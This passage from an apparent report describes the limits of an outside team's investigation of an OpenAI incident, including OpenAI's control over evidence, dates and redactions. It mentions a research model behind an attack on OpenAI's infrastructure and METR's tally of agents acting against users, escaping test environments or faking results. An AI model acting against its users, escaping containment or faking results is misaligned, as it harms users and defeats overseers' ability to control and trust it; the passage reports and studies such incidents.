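OpenAI supplied everything that Wijk and colleagues saw, and they couldn't search its systems themselves. OpenAI also set the period they examined, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message boards of May and the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. The agreed questions didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or how well it handled its own investigation. OpenAI's account is therefore the main source on the warnings that staff saw and did not act on. The team did not see that account before it was published and did not check it.

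OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the team's report. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the team paraphrased the rest. The team states that, except where noted, OpenAI cut nothing important to the report's conclusions. The team accepted the computing credits but no payment. It also acknowledges that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

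OpenAI otherwise cooperated. It extended the planned two-day visit to six days when the team pointed out gaps, and it supplied the larger set of transcripts the team used to correct its early mistakes. Locking away the research model after the attack was a sensible precaution, but it meant the team couldn't replay that model's sessions to test what had caused its decisions.

METR had by then documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the right to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The team at OpenAI was there at the company's invitation and could run GPT-5.6 Sol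 but not the research model behind most of the attack.
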